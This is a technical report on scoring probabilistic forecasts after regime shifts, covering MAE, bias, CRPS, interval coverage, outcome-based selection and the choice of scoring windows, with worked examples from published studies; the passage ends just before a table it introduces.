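# Evaluating probabilistic forecasts after a regime shift: MAE, MASE, bias, CRPS and interval calibration

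## Forecast distributions, regime shifts and the example used throughout

Forecast evaluation means comparing forecasts with the outcomes that followed, to find out how good they were and which method to trust next time. This is easiest when a series, such as monthly sales or daily hospital admissions, keeps behaving as it did before. It is harder after a regime shift, a lasting change in the process that generates the series. A new law or a pandemic can move a series to a new level within weeks, and forecasts based on the earlier data then tend to keep missing in the same direction.

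Analysts often score forecasts over such a period with one or more of five measures. Mean absolute error (MAE) is the average size of the misses, and mean absolute scaled error (MASE) divides it by the MAE of a simple benchmark on earlier data. Post-shift bias is the average of forecast minus outcome, so it shows whether the forecasts were too high or too low on average. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) measures how far the whole forecast distribution is from the outcome. Interval calibration concerns whether the forecast's intervals contain the stated share of outcomes. These measures can rank the same forecasts differently, mostly because they depend on different parts of a forecast.

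### The parts of a forecast

*Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) defines a probabilistic forecast as a probability distribution over the possible outcomes of a future event. That distribution is the forecast distribution. The paper cites an argument by the statisticians Gneiting and Katzfuss that all forecasts should take this form, since the future is uncertain and people make better decisions when they know how uncertain it is.

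Other kinds of forecast are summaries of the forecast distribution. A quantile is the value that the outcome stays below with a given probability. If the 10% quantile for next month's sales is 94, the forecast gives sales a 10% chance of falling below 94. The median is the 50% quantile. A forecast interval runs between two quantiles, so the central 80% interval runs from the 10% quantile to the 90% quantile. For a normal distribution, this is the mean plus or minus 1.28 standard deviations, a multiplier that Hyndman and Athanasopoulos tabulate in *Prediction intervals*, part of their forecasting textbook. With a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 5, the interval runs from 93.6 to 106.4.

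A point forecast is a single number that summarizes the forecast distribution. In the documentation of aeon, a Python toolkit for time series, that number is the mean, but this report uses the median. The two are equal for a symmetric distribution such as the normal.

The spread of a forecast distribution is usually estimated from past data. *Choice under uncertainty*, a chapter of an open forecasting textbook, describes the simplest method, which is to centre the distribution on the point forecast and use the standard deviation of past forecast errors as its spread. This works while new errors resemble past ones. After a regime shift, it can give an interval with the wrong centre, the wrong width or both.

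Every forecast also has an origin, which Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022) define in *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* as the last known data point from which the forecasting begins. The horizon is the number of steps from the origin to the date being forecast. Observations up to the origin are the training data, which the forecaster may use to fit a method. The later outcomes used to score the forecast are the test data. A forecast is out-of-sample only if it uses no information from after its origin.

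Evaluators can keep the forecast origin fixed or let it roll forward, and the choice matters a good deal around a shift. Suppose a series shifts in July. With the origin fixed in June, the forecaster predicts one to twelve months ahead without seeing any post-shift values. With a rolling origin, the forecaster issues a one-month forecast in June, another in July and so on, and every forecast after June's can use post-shift data. The rolling design therefore mixes how fast the method adapts with what the forecaster expected the shift to do, which is mostly what the fixed design measures.

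### Level, volatility, transition and disturbance

Econometricians usually use the term "structural break" and machine-learning researchers "concept drift", and both terms overlap heavily with "regime shift". Casini and Perron (2018), in *Structural Breaks in Time Series*, describe the usual model, in which *m* breaks divide a series into *m* + 1 regimes, each with constant coefficients. The simplest version is yₜ = μⱼ + uₜ, where yₜ is the value at time *t*, μⱼ is the average level in regime *j* and uₜ is noise.

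A level shift changes μ but not the noise. Britain's seat belt law of 31 January 1983 is a classic case. Harvey and Durbin analysed the monthly figures in *The effects of seat belt legislation on British road casualties*, and Commercial Motor's *Trial Goes Full Circle* quotes their estimate of a 23% fall in car drivers killed or seriously injured. In *Forecasting breaks and forecasting during breaks*, Castle, Fawcett and Hendry (2011) call such changes location shifts and describe unmodelled ones as the most pernicious source of systematic forecast failure. A model that has learned the old mean keeps forecasting a return to it, so its errors keep the same sign.

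A change in volatility alters the spread of the noise, and this alone can make forecasts worse. According to *Tests for Forecast Instability and Forecast Failure* (2018), a rise in the target's variance can ruin a predictor's forecasting power even if the predictor's relation to the target stays the same. However, volatility and level often change together. After Australia closed its borders in March 2020, the variance of monthly visitor arrivals became much smaller, but Hyndman and Rostami-Tabar (2024), in *Forecasting interrupted time series*, found that the variance was more stable after they took logarithms. Much of the apparent change in volatility therefore came with the collapse in the level.

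In a gradual transition, the series takes several periods to reach its new behaviour. The same arrivals series recovered gradually, and Hyndman and Rostami-Tabar modelled the recovery as a ramp that began in October 2021, some months before the official reopening. *Directional-Shift Dirichlet ARMA Models for Compositional Time Series with Structural Break Intervention* (2026) compares models on data from four regions in 2020 and early 2021. The model that treated the gradual transition as a sudden step, applying the full shift at once, produced intervals that were systematically too narrow during the adjustment.

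After a temporary disturbance, a series returns to something like its old behaviour. Melbourne's six COVID-19 lockdowns, which lasted from 5 to 111 days, disrupted the city's daily pedestrian counts in this way. Strictly, a temporary disturbance is not a regime shift, because the change does not last.

At the time, though, a forecaster may not know which of these is under way. *Road Casualties in Great Britain during the First Year with Seat-Belt Legislation* records that the British seat belt law began as a three-year experiment, so in 1983 nobody could be certain that it would stay in force. A strange month may also reflect no change at all. The econometricians Hendry and Mizon distinguish between a rare draw from a known distribution and an unanticipated shift in the distribution itself, and an explainer from the Oxford Martin School illustrates the difference with dice. With fair dice,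 ten sixes in a row come up about once in 60 million tries, and such a run leaves the odds unchanged. A cheat with a hidden magnet changes the odds, which corresponds to a regime shift.

### What the forecaster could know

Castle and colleagues list the requirements for forecasting a break. The break must be predictable, relevant information must exist and be available at the forecast origin, and the forecasting model must incorporate it. The forecaster also needs a workable way to select the model, and the forecasts must be accurate enough to use.

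They separate the regular drivers of a series from outside news that may explain a sudden shift. In a model of the demand for money, the regular drivers are prices, incomes and the cost of holding money instead of other assets. Their example of outside news is the Banking Act of 1984, which legalised interest-bearing sight deposits and so changed how much money people wanted to hold at given prices and incomes. A forecaster who watched only the economic series would have missed the cause of the shift.

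At any given forecast origin, a shift is therefore in one of three information states: unforeseen, announced, or already visible in the data. The standard for a good forecast differs between them. In *Forecaster's Dilemma*, Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) call a forecast distribution ideal relative to an information set if it is exactly the distribution of the outcome given that information. They simulate an outcome that varies around a mean, which itself differs from case to case. One forecaster knows the mean each time and issues a narrow distribution around it, while the other knows only the overall distribution and issues that. Both forecasts are ideal relative to what their makers know, so the difference in average absolute error, 0.64 for the informed forecaster and 0.80 for the uninformed one, is due entirely to information.

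Whether an evaluator should hold the missing information against the second forecaster depends on the purpose of the evaluation. *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions* (2026) argues that it is often more appropriate to judge calibration on a reduced information set, because the forecaster may not have had access to everything. *Cross-calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2015) introduces a stricter standard, under which a forecaster must make the best use of the other forecasters' information as well as their own. The lenient standard suits judging a forecaster's skill, but the strict one matters more to someone deciding whose forecasts to rely on, because missing information harms the user just as much whatever the reason for it.

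After an unforeseen shift, forecast errors mainly reflect the size of the shift. Hyndman and Rostami-Tabar forecast 2020 arrivals from data up to the end of 2019. The forecasts repeated the earlier pattern, but arrivals fell to near zero. That miss is weak evidence about the quality of the methods. An evaluator can still check whether the intervals allowed for occasional shifts in such series, and how the forecasts changed after this one.

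Whether a shift is unforeseen also depends on the forecaster. Castle and colleagues give the example of Captain Cook's arrival in New Zealand in October 1769, which a Maori on the shore could not have predicted but an observer on the Moon with suitable equipment could have. An evaluation therefore has to specify whose information it uses to decide whether a shift was unforeseen.

A forecaster has less excuse for missing a shift that was announced in advance. The British seat belt requirement came from the 1981 Transport Act and took effect early in 1983, according to TRL, a British transport research organisation. A forecaster working in late 1982 could know the date, though not the size of the effect. Ignoring the date would have been a fault in the forecast, but misjudging the size would have been more forgivable, provided that the forecast distribution was wide enough to reflect the uncertainty.

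Once the training data include the shift, the evaluator can fairly test how well a method learns from it. Hyndman and Rostami-Tabar's forecasts for 2021 drew on nine months of very low arrivals and were consistent with that recent history. But having only a few observations after a shift may be worse than having none. At the end of 2021, they fitted their ramp to just three months of recovery and greatly overestimated its slope, so their forecasts for 2022 were particularly poor.

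Forecast accuracy also depends on how long ago the shift happened and on the method used. At the end of 2021 the recovery in arrivals was barely visible, and the two adaptive models that Hyndman and Rostami-Tabar fitted, exponential smoothing and an autoregressive model (ARIMA), both forecast a fairly flat year. A year later both picked up the rising trend, and exponential smoothing came much closer to the outcome. In *Forecasting after the start of a break in trend*, Castle, Doornik and Hendry treat a run of growing one-step errors with the same sign as an early sign of a new trend. A single average over a rolling evaluation can thus combine forecasts made before the announcement, forecasts made after it, and forecasts made with post-shift data.

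### The running example

The example used throughout is a monthly series with no trend or seasonality. Each value is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 100 and standard deviation 5. On a known date, an intervention lowers the mean to 80, a drop of four standard deviations, and leaves the noise unchanged. Evaluators score forecasts for the twelve months that follow.

Real interventions seldom produce such a clean step. New York began charging drivers to enter central Manhattan on 5 January 2025, and the MTA, the region's transport authority, reported that traffic in the first week was 7.51% lower than a year earlier (MTA, 2025). MTA's *ICYMI* (2025) reports that 14% fewer vehicles entered the zone in August, measured against a baseline, and MTA's *ICYMI* (2026) reports an 11% fall in traffic at the first anniversary. The comparisons differ somewhat, but a single constant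 drop would be a rough description at best. The example omits these complications so that differences between the scores come only from the forecasts.

The forecast origin is the last month before the intervention. Each of five forecasters issues one normal distribution and uses it for all twelve months.

| Forecast | Mean | Standard deviation | Central 80% interval |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ideal | 80 | 5 | 73.6 to 86.4 |
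| Adjusted but wide | 80 | 15 | 60.8 to 99.2 |
| Partly adjusted | 84 | 5 | 77.6 to 90.4 |
| Unchanged | 100 | 5 | 93.6 to 106.4 |
| Unchanged but wide | 100 | 18.9 | 75.8 to 124.2 |

The Ideal forecast matches the new regime exactly. Adjusted but wide has the right centre but three times the necessary spread. Partly adjusted includes 16 points of the 20-point fall. Unchanged carries the old regime forward, as if the intervention had no effect. Unchanged but wide has the same centre as Unchanged, but its interval is wide enough to include 80. The value of 18.9 matters for interval coverage.

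The "Ideal" forecast is ideal only for someone who fully knows the new regime, and an announcement rarely provides that knowledge. Suppose a forecaster expects a fall of 20 points, but their uncertainty about its size is normally distributed with a standard deviation of about 14.1. The variance of that uncertainty adds to the variance of the monthly noise, which has a standard deviation of 5. Since 5² + 14.1² is roughly 15², their forecast should have a standard deviation of about 15, which makes "Adjusted but wide" the right forecast for them.

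Unchanged would be nearly right if the intervention came without warning. A forecaster who gave such a fall a 2% chance of happening next month should issue a distribution with a mean of 99.6 and a standard deviation of about 5.7, which is very close to Unchanged except for a small second hump around 80. In the example, the forecaster knows the date of the intervention, so this argument does not justify Unchanged.

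The scores for these forecasts in later sections are expected values under this model, meaning averages over many repetitions of the same twelve months. The scores from any single year would differ somewhat. For example, the mean of twelve outcomes varies around 80 with a standard deviation of 5/√12, or about 1.4 points.

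## Choosing the period to score: by date or by outcome

In the running example, evaluators score all twelve months after an intervention whose date everyone knew beforehand, whether the outcomes were ordinary or strange. Choosing only the most striking months once the outcomes are known, such as those with the largest falls, can give a deliberately distorted forecast a better score than an honest one, even though those months may seem a more relevant test.

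*Forecast verification for extreme value distributions* (2012) states that a fair check of calibration requires evaluators to choose the subset of cases independently of the observed values, because the forecaster did not know those values when issuing the forecast. A start date fixed by law meets this condition, as does anything else the forecaster could see at the forecast origin, such as the season or the current level of the series. A rule like "months in which the value fell below 75" fails it because the rule selects cases by their observed values.

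### The forecaster's dilemma

If evaluators look only at catastrophes, a forecaster does well by always predicting one. Lerch and colleagues call this the forecaster's dilemma. Besides the informed and uninformed forecasters described earlier, their simulation includes a biased one, who knows the mean in each case but deliberately adds 2.5 to it. Over all cases, the biased forecaster has an average absolute error of 2.51, by far the worst of the three. Among the largest 5% of outcomes, however, it has the lowest error, at 1.16, against 1.35 for the informed forecaster and 2.04 for the uninformed one. The CRPS shows the same reversal, so issuing a whole distribution does not solve the problem.

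The proof is short. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the distribution they actually believe. Let S₀(F, y) be a proper score for forecast F and outcome y, with lower values better, and let g be the true density of the outcome. Suppose the evaluator multiplies each score by a weight w(y) that depends on the outcome. The expected score is then

∫ w(y) S₀(F, y) g(y) dy.

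The density f\*(y) = w(y)g(y) / ∫ w(z)g(z) dz is the true density g reweighted by w and rescaled to integrate to one. The expected score above equals a constant times the expected value of S₀ when outcomes come from f\*. Since S₀ is proper, the best forecast is f\*, not g. The weighted score is therefore improper unless the weight is constant. Scoring only some outcomes is the special case where w is 1 for those outcomes and 0 for the rest.

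Choosing what to score by outcome can greatly distort the results. In the running example, the forecaster saw a 2% chance of a sudden fall from 100 to 80, and an honest forecast gives a value below 85 a probability of about 1.8%. Suppose an evaluator follows many such series and scores only those that ended below 85. The best forecast under that rule puts all of its probability below 85, so someone who predicted a collapse for every series would beat the honest forecaster despite being wrong about 98% of the time.

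Choosing a period by date can still amount to choosing it by outcome. If an evaluator picks March 2020 because arrivals collapsed then, the best score may go to someone who had predicted a collapse every year. Lerch and colleagues note that economists who had predicted the financial crisis of 2007/08 gained a reputation for superior foresight. Selecting by date is safe if forecasters knew the date in advance, or if the evaluator scores only forecasts issued after the shift was visible. To test forecasts issued before an unforeseen shift, the evaluator also needs to score quiet periods, when a warning would have been a false alarm.

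The effect also appears in real data. Lerch and colleagues compared four models of quarterly US growth from 1985 to mid-2011. Over all quarters, an autoregression whose coefficients and volatility could drift had a better CRPS than a plain autoregression, 0.292 against 0.330 one quarter ahead. Among quarters with growth below 0.1%, about a tenth of the sample, the plain model scored slightly better one quarter ahead, 0.654 against 0.659, and clearly better four quarters ahead, 0.870 against 0.970. For inflation, scoring only the high-inflation quarters made all four models look better at forecasting a year ahead than the current quarter, which is hard to believe. The dilemma is weaker where outcomes are highly predictable, though they rarely are in regime shifts. In the simulation, the ranking stayed correct when the noise was small.

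Selecting cases by the forecast instead of the outcome is safer, and Lerch and colleagues consider it unproblematic for checking calibration. In a contest between forecasters, though, it lets them influence which cases are scored, which they can't do if the period is set by a date fixed in advance. *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions* (Taggart, 2021) describes a hypothetical agency that compares two rainfall systems, A and B, on heavy-rain cases only. If a forecast of 20 mm from either system brings a case into the test, B's developers can have it forecast exactly 20 mm whenever they expect that to score better than A's forecast. If only A's forecast counts, A's developers can cap their forecasts at 19.9 mm and avoid the comparison altogether.

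### Weighting thresholds instead of outcomes

Evaluators who care most about extreme values can use the threshold-weighted CRPS. The ordinary CRPS takes every possible threshold z, squares the difference between the forecast probability of an outcome at or below z and what happened, and adds up the results. The weighted version gives some thresholds more influence:

twCRPS(F, y) = ∫ w(z) (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz.

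Here F(z) is the forecast probability that the outcome is at or below z, and 1{y ≤ z} is 1 if it was and 0 otherwise. The weight depends on the threshold and not on the outcome, so every case still counts, including false alarms. The squared difference at each threshold is a proper score, and a sum of proper scores with fixed weights is also proper. When Lerch and colleagues put all the weight on thresholds above 1.64, the correct order was restored, with scores of 0.018 for the informed forecaster, 0.019 for the uninformed one and 0.575 for the biased one.

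Taggart derives matching scores for point forecasts. To put all the weight of the absolute error above a threshold *t*, the evaluator raises any forecast or outcome below *t* to *t* and then takes the absolute difference. *Vernier* (2026), a paper on local weather forecasting, uses both scores to compare forecasts. It also groups cases by observed value, but only to diagnose errors such as underestimated strong winds.

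The choice of score can reverse a conclusion. Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared a physics-based weather model with three AI models on record-breaking heat, cold and wind in 2022 (*Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*). When they scored only the records that occurred, the physics-based model generally came first. When they used a threshold-weighted squared error over all cases, it did considerably worse than all three AI models at longer lead times. The physics-based model had forecast heat records about 1.5 times as often as they occurred, and scoring only the records that occurred left out its false alarms. However, for forecasts and outcomes equally far from the threshold, the weighted squared error penalises a false alarm three times as heavily as a miss, which may be the wrong balance for someone issuing flood warnings.

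In the simulations by Lerch and colleagues, the threshold-weighted CRPS was not consistently better than unweighted scores at detecting which of two forecasts was superior. With only twelve post-shift months, there may well be no outcome beyond the threshold. The score then depends only on how much probability each forecast put there, and the forecast that put the least scores best. Taillardat, Fougères and colleagues (2019), in *Extreme events evaluation using CRPS distributions*, prove that a forecast with the wrong tail can score almost as well as the true distribution. In one of their simulations, the ranking also changes with the threshold, so a forecaster could be tempted to report only the favourable thresholds.

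This weighting is unnecessary if an announced date fixes the period, but it is useful when a particular level matters, such as the number of patients that would fill a hospital.

### Regime labels taken from the outcome

Selecting by outcome also distorts checks of interval coverage. Suppose a forecaster issues a standard normal distribution and the outcomes follow it exactly. The central 80% interval runs from −1.28 to 1.28. An evaluator then keeps only outcomes greater than 1 in absolute value, which are 31.7% of all cases. This subset contains every miss, and misses are 20% of all cases, so the covered cases in it are 11.7% of the total. Coverage in the subset is therefore 11.7/31.7, or about 37%. For 90% intervals, coverage in the same subset is about 68%.

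Allen, Bhend and colleagues (2022), in *Weighted verification tools to evaluate univariate and multivariate forecasts*, found a similar distortion when they checked an ideal forecaster's calibration only on outcomes above a threshold. They propose comparing those outcomes with the forecast distribution conditional on exceeding the threshold. This fairly tests the predicted severity of such events, but not their predicted probability.

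This problem arises in *Do Time Series Foundation Model Benchmarks Hide Regime-Dependent Failures?* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), which tested traffic forecasts from Chronos-T5, Chronos-Bolt and Moirai. These three time-series foundation models are neural networks pretrained on many series and applied to new ones without retraining. The data were five-minute traffic speeds from Los Angeles (METR-LA) and the San Francisco Bay Area (PEMS-BAY), at sensors chosen because they were often congested in the training data. Wang and colleagues called a target period free-flowing if every speed in it was above 55 mph, congested if every speed was below 25 mph, and a transition otherwise.

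| Forecasts 60 minutes ahead | METR-LA | PEMS-BAY |
|---|---:|---:|
| MAE, all periods (mph) | 5.8 to 6.2 | 3.0 to 3.1 |
| MAE, transitions (mph) | 9.7 to 10.0 | 11.0 to 11.3 |
| Coverage of 90% intervals, transitions | 68% to 80% | 55% to 72% |

Chronos-Bolt has the lowest coverage, 54.9%, on PEMS-BAY. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the shape of the forecast distributions. At the edge of a traffic jam, speed will probably either stay high or collapse, but the models' intervals are centred on speeds in between. This explanation is plausible, but the labels are based on the speeds that followed the forecast. A road that was flowing freely at the forecast origin enters the transition group because its speed then fell, so the group includes many of the outcomes that were hard to predict.

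A rough calculation shows that, in the extreme case, labelling alone could produce even the worst result in the study. Absolute errors cannot be negative, so the overall MAE must be at least the transition MAE multiplied by the share of cases that are transitions. On PEMS-BAY, this limits transitions to about 27% of cases. Perfectly calibrated 90% intervals miss in 10% of cases. If all those misses fell in transitions, coverage there would be 63% if transitions made up 27% of cases, and 55% if they made up 22%.

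Coverage in the other regimes suggests that selecting transitions by outcome does not explain the whole shortfall. If perfectly calibrated 90% intervals had most of their misses in transitions, they would cover more than 90% of outcomes elsewhere. Wang and colleagues found coverage close to 90% in free flow and moderately lower in congestion, so the models' intervals must also cover too little over all cases combined. If transitions were a fifth of the cases and coverage elsewhere were 90%, Chronos-Bolt's overall coverage would be about 83%. That 7-point shortfall is a real failure, but it is much smaller than the 35-point shortfall in transitions.

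A simple baseline in the study draws its forecasts from the speeds that followed the same current speed at the same sensor in the training data. If traffic behaved the same way in the test period, these forecasts should be roughly calibrated, but their 90% intervals covered only about 82% of transitions. Labelling may account for much of that 8-point gap. The figure does not carry over directly to the foundation models, because the effect of labelling depends on the width and position of the intervals.

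An evaluator could determine whether the forecast is at fault by grouping cases with labels available at the forecast origin, such as current speed or the historical chance of a switch within the next hour given that speed. Wang and colleagues already calculate such chances for a method that mixes past speeds into the models' forecasts. A forecast that properly used this information should reach 90% coverage in the high-risk group as well, apart from sampling error, so a shortfall there would be the forecast's fault. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2024) likewise sorts cases by variables that represent the available information.

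### A split at a known date

In *Integer-Valued Functional Data Analysis for Measles Forecasting*, Kowal (2019) avoids this labelling problem by dividing the results at the introduction of the measles vaccine in 1963 and counting both quiet and epidemic weeks in each era. For each year from 1950 to 1980, except 1964, which had missing data, Kowal fitted models to all weekly case counts in Texas from 1928 up to the ninth week of that year and forecast the remaining weeks. This gave 14 years before the vaccine and 16 after it.

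Kowal's model is built for counts with a changing seasonal pattern. Its 95% intervals covered 96% of outcomes before the vaccine and 98% after it, while their median width fell from 543 cases to 78. The 95% intervals from a standard seasonal model (SARIMA) covered 79% of outcomes before the vaccine and 99% after it, and their median width rose from 2,947 cases to 3,759. The SARIMA intervals covered too few outcomes before the vaccine and were far too wide to be useful afterwards, probably because the training data still included the large epidemics. Since the split does not depend on the counts, selection by outcome cannot explain these changes.

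The post-vaccine average still combines very different situations, so it cannot show how quickly each model adapted. In 1965, nearly all the training data came from before the vaccine, but by 1980 the data included more than a decade of low counts.

### Forecast origins and the transition months

A single origin before the shift tests expectations more than adaptation. It also gives only one forecast at each horizon, as Hewamalage and colleagues point out, and the average score mixes short horizons with long ones. Rolling origins provide several forecasts at the same horizon. Evaluators also have to decide whether the training window expands, as in the measles study, or drops its oldest observations. An expanding window keeps the old regime in the training data indefinitely.

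Two simple methods show the difference in the running example. The naive forecast repeats the last observed value, and the other method forecasts the average of the last three months. Neither uses the announcement. The table gives their expected MAE for rolling one-month-ahead forecasts.

| Forecast origin and months scored | Naive forecast | Three-month average |
|---|---:|---:|
| Fixed before the shift, months 1–12 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
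| Rolling, months 1–12 | 6.8 | 6.9 |
| Rolling, months 1–3 | 10.4 | 13.6 |
| Rolling, months 4–12 | 5.6 | 4.6 |

With a fixed origin, both methods miss by the full size of the drop. With rolling origins, their errors over the year are nearly equal. The naive forecast reaches the new level after one month but then repeats the noise in each month's value, while the three-month average takes longer to catch up but is more accurate afterwards. Someone who expects frequent shifts might therefore prefer the naive forecast, and someone planning for a settled period should prefer the average. Evaluators should report the transition months and the settled months separately, because the twelve-month figure hides this difference.

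The boundary between the transition and the settled months needs the same care as the start date. Here it follows from the methods, because from the fourth forecast onwards the three-month average contains only post-shift data. In practice, evaluators could take it from the policy's timetable or fix a number of months beforehand. If they instead end the transition when the errors become small, the settled months will score well because of how they were chosen.

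### Choosing the length of the window afterwards

The near-tie at twelve months also depends on where the window ends. Over six months, the naive forecast has the lower expected MAE, 8.0 against 9.1. Over 24 months, the three-month average has the lower expected MAE, 5.7 against 6.2. The ranking reverses at month 13. An analyst could therefore favor either method just by choosing a reasonable-looking window.

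Real data are also noisy, so the ranking may change several times in the first year, and stopping at a favourable moment makes luck look like a result. Ending the window once the series "has recovered" also selects by outcome, because the window's length then depends on the values being scored. So does estimating the start date from the series, because a statistical search for a break tends to place it where the data moved most.

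Evaluators can mostly avoid choosing the period by outcome if they write down the start, the transition length and the end before they calculate any scores. The scoring period should suit the decision that the forecasts serve, such as a twelve-month budget, and should cover whole years if the data are seasonal. If the results are already known, it is better to show the average score for every window length from one month upwards, so that readers can see whether the best-scoring forecast depends on where the window ends.

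## Mean absolute error and post-shift bias

Once evaluators have fixed the scoring period, MAE and post-shift bias are the simplest scores to calculate, because they need only the point forecasts and the outcomes. Let fₜ be the forecast for month *t* and yₜ the outcome, so that the error is eₜ = fₜ − yₜ. Over *n* months,

MAE = (1/n) Σ |eₜ|

bias = (1/n) Σ eₜ.

Bias keeps the sign of each error, so misses in opposite directions cancel. Economists often subtract the forecast from the actual value rather than the reverse, so a positive bias in an economics paper may mean that the forecasts were too low. MAE and bias are both in the units of the data, so averaging them across series of different magnitudes requires scaling them first.

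The absolute value of the bias cannot exceed the MAE, and the two are equal only if no two errors have opposite signs. An MAE of 20 with a bias of +19 therefore means nearly all of the error came from over-forecasting, which is typical after a fall that the forecaster missed.

If the errors follow a normal distribution with mean *b* and standard deviation *s*, the expected MAE is

s√(2/π) · exp(−b²/2s²) + b · [1 − 2Φ(−b/s)],

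where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. With no bias, only the first term remains, and the MAE is about 0.8 times the standard deviation of the noise. As the bias grows, the first term vanishes and the MAE approaches the size of the bias. In the running example, where *s* is 5, the five forecasts have these expected scores:

| Forecast | Post-shift bias | Expected MAE |
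|---|---:|---:|
| Ideal | 0 | 3.99 |
| Adjusted but wide | 0 | 3.99 |
| Partly adjusted | +4 | 5.20 |
| Unchanged | +20 | 20.0 |
| Unchanged but wide | +20 | 20.0 |

Ideal ties with Adjusted but wide, and the two Unchanged forecasts tie with each other, because neither measure depends on the spread of the forecast distribution.

MAE is also not very sensitive to a small bias. A bias of 1 point raises the expected MAE only from 3.99 to 4.07, because the error grows in some months and shrinks in almost as many others. Even the 4-point bias of Partly adjusted, which is nearly as large as the noise, raises it by only 30%. MAE doesn't show the direction of the bias either. A forecast of 76, which overestimates the fall, has the same expected MAE as Partly adjusted but a bias of −4. If the series were hospital admissions, a hospital using Partly adjusted would tend to prepare too many beds, while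 one using the forecast of 76 would tend to prepare too few.

### Medians, means and skewed outcomes

The median minimises the expected absolute error. Suppose a forecaster raises a point forecast by a tiny amount. The absolute error grows by that amount if the outcome is below the forecast and shrinks by the same amount if it is above. Raising the forecast therefore reduces the expected error as long as the outcome is more likely to be above it than below it, which is true until the forecast reaches the median. The change in squared error also depends on how far the outcome is from the forecast, so the mean minimises the expected squared error.

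The choice between the two can matter a lot if the distribution is skewed. In *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, Gneiting (2009) simulated a volatile asset value that is usually small but occasionally very large. A forecaster who knew the true mean each day had an MAE of 0.97, while a "pessimist" who forecast 0.05 every day had a slightly lower MAE of 0.96. The informed forecaster had a much lower squared error, 5.07 against 7.61.

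The informed forecaster had the correct distribution but lost on MAE because they reported its mean instead of its median. The median in this simulation is 0.455 times the mean, and reporting it lowers the MAE to 0.86, the best attainable. But the simulated values average 1 in the long run, so the median forecasts are biased, about 0.55 too low on average.

Uncertainty about a regime shift can produce this skew even if the ordinary noise is symmetric. Suppose the intervention in the running example faces a court challenge and has only a 30% chance of going ahead. The forecast distribution then has a large hump around 100 and a smaller one around 80, with a mean of 94 and a median of about 97.2. Over many such cases, the median has a lower expected MAE than the mean (8.4 against 8.8) but a bias of +3.2, while the mean has no bias. The median forecast will on average be about 17.2 too high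 if the intervention goes ahead and 2.8 too low if it doesn't. The bias after one shift is therefore weak evidence of whether the forecaster reported the right summary.

Evaluators can avoid penalising forecasters for reporting the wrong summary by specifying either the score or the summary to report. *Direction Augmentation in the Evaluation of Armed Conflict Predictions* (2023) recommends this, following Gneiting. It describes scoring a reported mean by absolute error as incoherent, because a forecaster who knew the rule would have reported the median. If forecasters report medians, it is useful to report the share of outcomes below the forecast alongside the average error. That share should be about half, but for Partly adjusted it would be about 79%.

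Retail sales show how large the conflict between the two measures can be. *Beyond Model Ranking* (Nie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses data from the M5 forecasting competition, which cover daily sales of individual products in Walmart stores. Many products sell nothing on most days and then sell in bursts. The paper groups the series by features of the training data, such as the share of days without sales, and scores forecasts for the following seven days. It also includes two "oracle" reference forecasts, which directly target the median or the mean of demand.

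| Oracle forecast | Total absolute error / total sales | Overall bias | Bias, high-variability series |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Median | 0.668 | −35% | −94% |
| Mean | 0.738 | +4% | +2% |

The oracle median had the lowest absolute error of the six forecasts compared and by far the most uneven bias. Its bias was close to zero for steady series, but it missed nearly all of the sales for the most variable ones. A shop that ordered by the median would have stocked almost none of those products.

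Nie and colleagues found the same conflict within a single model when they took both the mean and the median of the same Chronos-Bolt forecast distributions. The median had the lower relative absolute error, 0.672 against 0.703, but under-forecast total sales by 19%, while the mean was within 1% of the total. About 5% of the medians were negative, which is impossible for sales, so the choice of the median does not explain the whole shortfall. These data do not test adaptation to a regime shift, but they show that a large bias can come from the choice of summary rather than from a failure to adapt.

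### Errors that cancel

Suppose a forecast is 10 points too high for six months and 10 points too low for the next six. Its MAE is 10, but its bias is zero, so bias alone would not distinguish it from an ideal forecast. This could happen if a series collapsed and then rebounded while the forecaster predicted a constant level midway between the low and high values.

Seong and Lee (2025), in *Are the Bank of Korea's Inflation Forecasts Biased Toward the Target?*, found a less extreme version of this in official forecasts. They compared the Bank's forecasts with half-yearly inflation from 1999 to 2024. At horizons from zero to four quarters, the average error was no more than 0.3 percentage points and was not significantly different from zero at the 5% level. They then divided the forecasts by whether inflation was above the Bank's target around the time of the forecast. At horizons of one and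 three quarters, the forecasts were too high when inflation was below the target and too low when it was above. These errors, both towards the target, offset each other in the overall average.

This split mostly avoids the selection problem described earlier, because it depends on inflation when the Bank made the forecast rather than on the outcome. However, the labels use inflation for the whole quarter in which the Bank published, and some of those figures were released after the forecast.

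*Latent-Regime Bias Auditing for Volatility Forecasting* (Chagas, Bento and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar check to 16 methods of forecasting market volatility. It sorted the test cases into calm, intermediate and stressed markets, using only data available at the forecast origin. PatchTST, a neural network, had an overall bias of zero to three decimal places but the highest score, 3.49, on the paper's index of hidden bias, which compares a model's worst bias in any market state with its overall bias. The best model scored 0.73.

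The index somewhat exaggerates the contrast because its denominator includes the overall bias, so a model with almost no overall bias tends to score badly. PatchTST also had the highest MAE of the 16 methods, 0.026 against 0.016 for the lowest, so an evaluator who looked at MAE would not have chosen it anyway.

### Why a level shift produces persistent bias

Econometricians use the term "equilibrium-correction models" for models that keep forecasting a return to a long-run level, such as the old mean after a level shift. A simple version is

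fₜ₊₁ = yₜ + α(μ − yₜ),

where μ is the estimated long-run level and α is the share of the gap that the model expects to close in one month. Suppose the true level moves to μ\* while everything else stays the same. The next outcome is then yₜ + α(μ\* − yₜ) plus noise. Subtracting it from the forecast leaves an average error of α(μ − μ\*), which is the same every month. In the running example the months are independent, so α is 1 and the bias is the full 20 points. With α at 0.3 it would be 6 points, but it would last just as long.

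According to *Forecasting* (2020), a broad review of the field, Clements and Hendry showed in the late 1990s that forecasts from such models are not robust to abrupt changes in the equilibrium. The review also describes a remedy by Hendry, differencing the correction term so that the old level drops out. Several versions reduce the model to a form of naive forecast, and these are often hard to beat.

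Re-estimating the model each month also reduces the bias, but the reduction can take years if the training window keeps all the old data. The table shows the expected bias of four rolling forecasts in the running example. The last forecast averages all data to date, beginning five years before the shift.
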